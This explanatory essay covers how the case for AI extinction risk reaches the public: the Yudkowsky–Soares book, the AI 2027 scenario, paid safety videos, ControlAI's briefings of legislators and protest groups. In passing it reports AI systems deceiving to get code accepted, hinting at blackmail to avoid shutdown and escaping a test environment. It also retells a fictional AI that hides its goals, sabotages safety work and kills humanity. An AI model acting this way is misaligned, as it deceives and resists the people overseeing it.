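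The book proposes a treaty under which the leading countries would stop AI from advancing. Inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, and it would be illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Companies use tens of thousands to train a leading model. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways of training AI. If a country outside the treaty built a dangerous data centre and ignored every warning, the member countries would bomb the data centre, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last for decades, and suggest using the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. MIRI has since published a draft agreement, which it describes as the first of its kind (MIRI, 2025).

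Alexander thinks this follows from the book's assumptions and is close to how countries already control nuclear weapons. He would have spent fewer pages on the inspectors and more on how to get China and the United States to sign.

### A bestseller, by one measure

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction and number 8 for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI has published these ranks but no sales figure. MIRI (2025) says only that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in.

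The book's bestseller rankings are weak evidence of public demand. Three months before publication, Soares asked supporters to preorder it so that it would make the bestseller lists and attract national attention, and people who already agreed with him probably bought many of the first copies. The interviews reached more people than the book. MIRI counts millions of views for the authors' appearances, on programmes including Ezra Klein's podcast and Hank Green's videos.

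The book's endorsers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the geneticist George Church. Soares reports that he approached about seven national security professionals; five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. He concludes that people are ready for blunt talk. But few of the famous people he wrote to without prior contact replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, so the response was much weaker among the people whose agreement would matter most.

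Not everyone who endorsed the book said that extinction was certain, either. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, wrote that superhuman AI "would almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, made a far weaker claim, recommending the book as an account of risks that advanced AI "could pose".

Journalists disagreed sharply. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found the argument credible and could see no way out, though he hoped the authors were wrong. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called them earnest and "not grifters", but thought they had no scientific case. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but poorly developed, while Transformer's *Book Review* said the book ought to be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had hoped the book would explain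 why so many experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but complained in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it did not.

MIRI says members of Congress have told it that the book affected their thinking, but it also says it is too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. Three months after publication, MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked.

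### Worried readers who reject the certainty

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who also fear AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* calls the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die, and his only change would be to add "probably" before "dies". Alexander recommends the book to ordinary readers, but he puts his own p(doom) below 25% and guesses that MIRI's is between 95% and 99%.

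He objects most to the Sable story, in which a new technique suddenly makes one AI much smarter than all the others. He thinks the authors needed this invention to get from the gradual progress most specialists expect to the sudden leap MIRI expects. If they really think such a leap is likely, he writes, they should have argued for it, because it is their main disagreement with everyone else.

Clara Collier makes the same point more forcefully in *More Was Possible*. She explains that the book's pessimism depends on humanity having only one try to align a superintelligence. That is true if AI leaps from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful, because nothing learned from the harmless systems would carry over. But if AI improves step by step, people can catch its first attempts at deception and learn from them. The book covers the sudden leap in two sentences of its introduction and never argues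 for it.

Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on a fast leap. She doesn't believe him, and she seems to be right that his certainty depends on one, since it is hard to be sure that every attempt will fail if there are many. Gradual progress gives people chances to learn, but it would still be dangerous because they have to take those chances while racing their competitors.

Collier also says the authors use evidence only when it suits them. They now argue that AIs will have alien goals because developers grow them, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed programmers would write an AI by hand. They cite Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of alien behaviour. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

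Later events have not settled the argument. The Claude agent that alarmed Christiano deceived people just to get its code accepted, and they found out. Collier would expect trouble to begin this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that catching a weak system is little evidence about one strong enough to avoid being caught.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public book talk at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin for 35, and answered audience questions for another 13. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, had collected objections from colleagues and put them to Soares. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

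Audience members could answer a short anonymous poll on their phones before and after the event. It used the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven probability bands, from under 5% to above 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, covers the 89 people whose two sets of answers they could match.

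The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was because it can only move by a whole band. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much they had heard of the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
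|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People new to the argument changed their estimates most. They started with much the same estimates as everyone else at the event but ended more worried than those who knew the argument well. Their confidence in their answers also rose more, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

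The two experts who moved down show very little. If each had been equally likely to move either way, both would have gone down one time in four. It is more telling that no expert moved up. Outside that group, 29 of 79 people did, and if the experts had been just as easy to persuade, the chance that none of the ten would move up is

(50/79)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

So an hour with one of the argument's best-known advocates had less effect on people who thought they already knew the argument. That fits the forecasting studies, in which well-informed sceptics barely changed their minds. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and some people may have called themselves experts partly because they had heard nothing new.

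A larger weakness is that only people who wanted to hear about a book with this title came, and 93% of those in the study already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Participants were also told to assume that nobody gets in the companies' way. For these reasons, the 70% that the paper reports (the middle of the 60–80% band) is no guide to what the public thinks. The instruction can't explain the change, though, because it was the same both times.

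Other problems do affect the change. Another 40 people answered the first poll but have no matching second answer. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first poll was

6.4 × 89 ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 points

People who have just listened to a speaker also tend to give the answer he would like, even when they answer anonymously, and the speaker here was an author of both the book and the study. The study had no control group that heard a different talk. It is still decent evidence that hearing the case live can raise interested newcomers' estimates by the end of an evening. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so whether the rise lasts is unknown.

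It also can't tell us whether bluntness helped, because everyone heard the same blunt speaker.

### Would a hedged message work better?

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would answer this, though existing studies test related questions. Researchers would give one group an argument ending "everyone will die" and another group the same argument ending "there is a one in four chance that everyone will die", then compare what the two groups believed and did some weeks later.

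Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three alarming articles about AI, which the researchers labelled "Doomsday". Afterwards the readers had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the book's subject. In the main part of the experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles that described AI in either humanlike or mechanical terms, and the wording made little or no difference. This hints that a text's content, including how confident its claims are, matters more than its style.

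A shorter text can also have some effect. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. But people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed, and readers who have just finished a warning know which answer is expected.

Including counterarguments may make a warning about AI much less persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans read arguments for AI risk. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates of the risk than raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which is roughly what happened at Harvard, where estimates rose. The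 poll gives advocates a practical reason to leave out objections, but doing so would hardly be honest.

The strongest evidence against the book's approach comes from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that the foundation tested messages on 1,063 people, and that messages about extinction did worst at mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The paper criticises the book's title, arguing that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the message. It adds that nobody has personal experience to connect with an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child.

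In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of topics worked with liberal and conservative men and women. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then to future catastrophe.

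These results are a good reason not to open with extinction when talking to the general public. But the tests compared subjects, not degrees of confidence, so they don't show that a speaker who does talk about extinction should sound less sure of it. They also measured what moves people to act or what they like hearing, whereas MIRI wants listeners to understand one danger. Someone who joins a campaign about children and chatbots may never support a halt to superintelligence.

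Being blunt can mean naming the danger or claiming to be nearly certain of it, and people often conflate the two. In Toronto, Christiano named the danger without claiming near certainty. He warned his audience of death by AI accident but put even the pessimistic case at about 50%. Most of Soares's arguments for courage support only naming the danger. They give someone who puts the risk at 25% a reason to say so plainly, but not to claim it is 95%.

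Near-certainty is also risky if events seem to go well. A commenter on MIRI's strategy for 2024 worried that a few years of apparent progress on alignment, real or not, would destroy the institute's credibility and leave nobody listening to its other warnings. A MIRI supporter replied that if the institute was wrong about how hard alignment is, people *should* trust it less. That answer is honest, but it doesn't address the case the commenter feared most, where the progress is an illusion and the public can't tell.

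## The "AI 2027" scenario, online videos and paid influencers

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), came out five months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and gives its warning almost entirely as a story. It follows an imaginary AI company from the summer of 2025 until its AI kills everyone or, in a second ending, humans keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced it. Eli Lifland ranks first in the all-time forecasting table of RAND, an American research institute. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more fun to read.

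Kokotajlo had already written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and US limits on chip exports.

### A takeover with dates

"AI 2027" calls its fictional company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed.

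The next events in the story follow the steps of the argument about misaligned AI. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 by rewarding it for succeeding at hard tasks, but can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 comes to want to do research and gain influence, and cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It hides this because OpenBrain will let it design its successor as long as it looks safe. The safety team finds hints that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and writes a memo, which someone leaks to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to slow down, with DeepCent only two months behind.

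In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and within months Agent-5 is advising most senior officials in Washington. During 2028 it fills special economic zones with robots that build more robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs end an arms race by proposing a joint successor, which both governments believe will look after humanity. By mid-2030 people are in the way of the successor's factories, so it infects nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

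The other ending begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers and moves to a safer kind of AI. Humans survive, though a small committee ends up with extraordinary power.

In *AI 2027*, a panel of figures changes as the reader scrolls, and boxes and lettered appendices explain the reasoning. Separate papers forecast computing power, dates and the goals an AI might have. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the computing figures went more or less straight into the story, but the papers on dates came late and mainly explained what the authors already thought. A reader could easily assume instead that they calculated the dates first and then wrote a story to fit. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they changed little.

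### What a story gains and what it costs

Lifland thought people kept mentioning an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. A story helps readers who can't imagine how software could kill anyone, because they can picture a treaty, a factory and an infection. It also gives critics something definite to dispute, and the authors planned to award prizes for the best rival scenarios. The authors themselves learned from the writing when they spent a while on a happy ending in which solving alignment takes much longer than a few months, and couldn't come up with international politics they found believable.

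The price is that each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. Take five steps:

1. AI takes over AI research within a few years.
2. The resulting system has goals that nobody intended.
3. Its developers see warning signs and carry on.
4. It gains control of industry and the armed forces.
5. It kills everyone.

Suppose each step is 80% likely if the ones before it have happened. Each looks like a good bet, but the chance of all five is

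0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%

A reader who finds every step believable may think the ending is about 80% likely too. In the extreme version of this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

Sceptics can misuse the same calculation by splitting the story into twenty steps, giving each an 80% chance, and multiplying them to get about 1%. But many of those steps, such as the theft of a model or the exact vote of a committee, could go differently without saving anyone. An AI might also kill people in a way the story leaves out, so the chance of extinction could be much higher than the chance of this particular story.

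Lifland accepts that most of the details will turn out wrong. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they chose for Agent-4, but the story needed it to want something. He also explained why picking the likeliest event for each month would make a poor forecast. If every month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, the likeliest month is always an ordinary one. Yet over three years the chance of at least one extraordinary event is

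1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the last of the five steps. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that killing everyone with engineered germs is far from the "slam-dunk" it appears to be in the race ending, because the story gives great new powers to only one side. By that point in the story, AI has already cured most diseases, so one might expect people to have better defences too. Kokotajlo answers that in this ending nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to humans, so people have no capable AI to defend them. That answer is consistent with the story, but it means the deaths follow easily only if every powerful AI is already against humans.

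### Who read it

Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox say that millions of people have read the scenario. Yoshua Bengio recommended it. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* opens with Douthat asking when Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, will be fully operational.

JD Vance, the US vice president, later told Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". Asked about a pause, Vance worried that China might not pause too, which is much the same reasoning officials follow in the scenario's race ending. One critic concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him. Others were pleased that he had treated a pause as conceivable at all.

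*AI 2027* was expressly a forecast, not a recommendation. In July 2026 its authors published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which does recommend a course of action. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

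### The moving date

The title *AI 2027* has caused its authors a lot of trouble. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, but they did not think AGI would probably arrive by then. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 5% considers 2027 the most likely year, but doesn't reach a 50% chance until the end of 2030. The authors added a note about this to the website in November 2025.

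Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. The table gives the date by which each man saw even odds, except in the last row:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI that a lab values above all its human programmers | mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | earlier by a similar amount |
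| August 2026 | AI that could replace all of a lab's human researchers | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | the same | probably during 2027 | probably during 2027 |

When the forecast dates moved later, the press treated the change as a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *Inc* told readers that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although people survive until 2030 even in the scenario's race ending. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that several outlets compared its old most likely year with its new median estimate, which made the change look bigger than it was. The complaint is fair, but the project had chosen to put the earlier and more dramatic year in the title of *AI 2027*.

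In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The best AI scored 74.5% on a programming test where they had predicted 85% by mid-2025. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly beat their prediction of $18 billion.

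The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The big change came in November, after METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI's own contribution now explained about 80% of the extra speed. The part due to AI therefore multiplies the old pace by roughly

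1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace a lab's researchers to arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

凤凰网 reported his reaction and said in its headline that he had changed his position, but it also set out the weaknesses in the evidence. METR's speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also removed from the public version of its report the evidence that extra computing power couldn't explain the change.

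Less than three months earlier, an AI-driven speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model. That is a reason to distrust the model as well as to worry about 2027. Still, people who expected fast progress have lately made more accurate predictions than those who didn't. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, whom many accused of hype, had been only slightly too optimistic.

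"AI 2027" will face more ridicule if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, AI safety advocates have also become a joke by 2028 because the disasters they predicted haven't happened, while the AI waits until it is sure of winning. An uneventful year would therefore be little evidence about whether AI is safe, but it would count against the scenario's predictions of what AI can do.

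### From text to video

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, turned *AI 2027* into a YouTube video for around $50,000 plus staff time. Robert Miles had been explaining AI safety on YouTube for years by then, and many people in the field say his videos first got them interested in it. More recent efforts try to reach people who would never look for the subject.

In April 2026 Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* investigated this move into video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reprints her article, which gives these audiences:

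| Video or channel | Audience |
|---|---|
| All videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, in 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 views |
| One YouTube collaboration that ControlAI paid for | 1.6 million views |
| An episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million views |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat | 5.8 million views |
| *Species*, Drew Spartz's channel about AI safety | over 300,000 subscribers |

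One paid collaboration reached about 200 times as many viewers as everything on ControlAI's own channel, which probably explains why campaigners started hiring people who already had an audience.

Spartz's most successful video was about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. He has since moved towards stories about how an AI might take over, because he thinks they stir "the most primal caveman emotion".

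### What a minute of attention costs

In Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which channels give donors the best value. They compared channels by quality-adjusted minutes watched per dollar spent. To adjust for quality, they multiplied the minutes by scores for the quality of the audience, how accurately the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits the aims of AI safety.

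Suppose a video costs $50,000 and gets a million views, and the average viewer watches 8 minutes. That makes 8 million minutes, or 160 per dollar. With all three scores at 1 the result stays at 160, but a judge who gives 0.5 for each gets

160 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20

So two people can agree on every view and every dollar and still disagree by a factor of eight.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives an overall figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, or less than a cent a minute, which is a very low price for attention. Mox used the figure to promote a plan to pay twenty creators for three months, so it had an incentive to present a favorable one.

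The estimates measure only attention, and a commenter called lucia objected that they leave out whether watching a video changes anything in the world. Martin Percy, a film director, made a similar point and suggested interactive videos that test what viewers have learned.

Someone may click on the word "murder" out of curiosity and leave unconvinced, or watch to the end because they already agreed. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind *SciShow*, made the episode that ControlAI sponsored and has interviewed one of the people who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He told Tiku that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers could also understand the argument and remain unpersuaded. To find out whether a video changes minds, someone would have to question viewers before and after, as the poll at Soares's Harvard book talk did, and compare them with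 people who had watched something else.

Tiku reports that some of the videos focus on how to measure the pace of AI progress, or on existing systems that behaved unexpectedly, rather than on the worst forecasts.

### Who pays the influencers

ControlAI paid creators directly. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 projects in about a year, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. The work could cover jobs as well as catastrophe.

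Another programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, set no such quota. Its organisers repeatedly told the creators that they didn't have to post about AI, and one organiser told Transformer (*Plz Don’t Kill Us*) that it takes real effort to avoid running "an indoctrination camp".

The campaign groups talked openly to Tiku about the payments, and Green's episode was a declared paid post. Tiku didn't accuse the groups of hiding their sponsorship, but she didn't establish that every creator had told viewers about it.

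The accusation that money created the whole movement is older than her article. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he alleged a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has also criticised the funding of AI Impacts.

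Sacks is right that there is a lot of money. Tiku reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get people to take existential risk from AI seriously. But the money went to universities, think tanks and other elite institutions, and the donors began paying for popular videos only recently. If their money had created the public's distrust of AI, we would also expect existential risk to rank high among people's worries. Research by the Seismic Foundation, which itself campaigns on AI risk, found that people rank it last among their possible worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

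Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute replied that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed the same declaration on AI, which is hard to attribute to one set of donors. These four don't necessarily fear extinction, however. Kokotajlo denied that the warnings were meant to help the AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many safety advocates were too close to those companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

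Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, objected to the money on both sides. She thinks the money has made AI safety something politicians either embrace or resist, and has drawn attention away from civil rights.

The same dispute has arisen in journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticises the Tarbell Center, which uses donors' money to place reporters in newsrooms. Tarbell's director replied that donors have no say over what the reporters write.

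### The industry's campaign

AI companies and their investors also paid influencers, but less openly. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*. One sample script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-leaning audiences, and those audiences would not have learned who was paying.

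The client was Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI. *Wired* first reported the story. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) names the companies the group considers responsible, but the group campaigns against big technology companies and is hardly neutral.

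*The Influence Machine* puts the political money at $140 million, most of it still unspent. That is more than a hundred times what the Future of Life Institute's video programme would spend in a year at its planned rate. The comparison overstates the safety side's financial disadvantage, because the $140 million is for elections as well as influencers, and the safety movement's donors have spent far more than the budget of one video programme.

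According to Obsolete, reporters also linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was named "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent rhetoric of the kind that industry figures had blamed for an attack on Sam Altman's home.

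## Briefings for legislators and protests

Besides paying YouTubers to reach millions of viewers, ControlAI explained the danger to British legislators a few at a time. It began the briefings in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Most of what is known about the meetings comes from Leticia García Martínez, who leads the campaign and has written two accounts of it, so it reflects her own view of her work.

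In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls that she started by looking for legislators who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to strangers, and more accepted than she had expected. She kept writing to people who didn't reply, and asked everyone she met to introduce her to a colleague. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and many MPs therefore welcomed a 45-minute briefing. She estimates that at least 80% of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from asking ChatGPT for help with things like speeches.

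By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators and the rest to their staff only. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 42% were for MPs and 35% for members of the House of Lords. Most of the others were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

### What worked in the room

García Martínez expected legislators to ask "How so?" if she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", and she felt that a campaigner lacked the authority to answer convincingly. So she quoted the one-sentence statement of 2023 and handed over the list of people who had signed it, on which one reader noticed Bill Gates's name. The list made legislators want to know why the people building AI were worried, and she waited until then to explain.

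She told them that developers grow an AI rather than build it, and that bridges, medicines and aircraft all have to pass safety tests before use. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. She kept the argument simple because politicians have to defend their positions later in their own words.

Some objections came up repeatedly. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A legislator was sure that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone, or suspected the chief executives of hype. She replied to the last group that Hinton had left Google to speak out and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Another legislator interrupted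 her to ask what a legislator was supposed to do about it, and since then she has brought up practical steps earlier. A legislator's party made much less difference than she expected.

### What the signatures show

ControlAI asks legislators to support a short public statement that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Legislators who support it also call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. MPs and staff who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The figures for May 2026 come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares the campaign with others in Britain.

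| By | Briefings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | over 70 legislators | 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 126 with legislators, 14 with staff only | over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | over 160 meetings | 125 |

Between May 2025 and February 2026 the number of supporters grew by about 75, while García Martínez gave only about 55 more introductory briefings to legislators. Some people must therefore have signed long after their own briefing, shared a meeting with a colleague, or signed without a briefing, so the ratio of 125 to 160 does not show that the briefing persuades almost four legislators in five.

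Her account fits this. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, legislators began recruiting one another. Constituents were also writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website. She says the aim was to create common knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety had tried to do among researchers in 2023. But if legislators sign because trusted colleagues have signed, the later signatures are weaker evidence that the argument convinced them.

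Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) signed. Supporters could sign without thinking extinction likely, because the statement attributes that fear to other people. Still, the campaign shows that politicians will sign a text that mentions extinction, which is some support for MIRI's advice to name the danger openly. García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress also made legislators more receptive.

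ControlAI now wants superintelligence prohibited for the foreseeable future, though its statement doesn't ask for this. The House of Lords debated the threat twice in January 2026, including one debate on an international moratorium. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. By July, Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the push for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat (Fortune, 2026).

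ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and that the group plans to expand in the United States and open in every other G7 country. It will face more competition from other lobbyists in Washington. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by just four technology companies in 2024.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

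Protest groups try to pressure politicians and companies. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. Stop AI, a smaller group based around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence.

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence and differ most over whether to break the law. PauseAI holds permitted marches and rallies, lobbies legislators and collects signatures. Stop AI practises civil disobedience. In 2025 its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. That September Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, and others fasted outside Google DeepMind in London.

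Neither has drawn crowds as large as the climate movement's. About 60 people came to one of PauseAI's larger protests, outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Online followings are larger but are weaker evidence of support, since anyone can join PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord.

Research on other causes suggests that disruption can both help and hurt a movement. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking highways made people identify less with the protesters and support them less, though such tactics attract attention well. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that when one group used radical tactics, people became more favourable to a moderate group with the same cause, because it looked reasonable by comparison.

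Violent protest seems less effective than nonviolent protest. In *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black protest in the 1960s, Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, who were more sympathetic to civil rights, while violent protests moved them towards the Republicans.

None of these studies is about AI. If the second one applies, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look moderate, but only to people who can tell the two groups apart, and many may not be able to. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) had to explain to readers which was which.

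### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit bottle of fuel at Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. About an hour and a half later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

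The FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) describes the document's three parts in *Criminal Complaint*. In the first, "Your Last Warning", the author writes of having "killed/attempted to kill" Altman and lists names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. The second is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman, in case he survived, urging him to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

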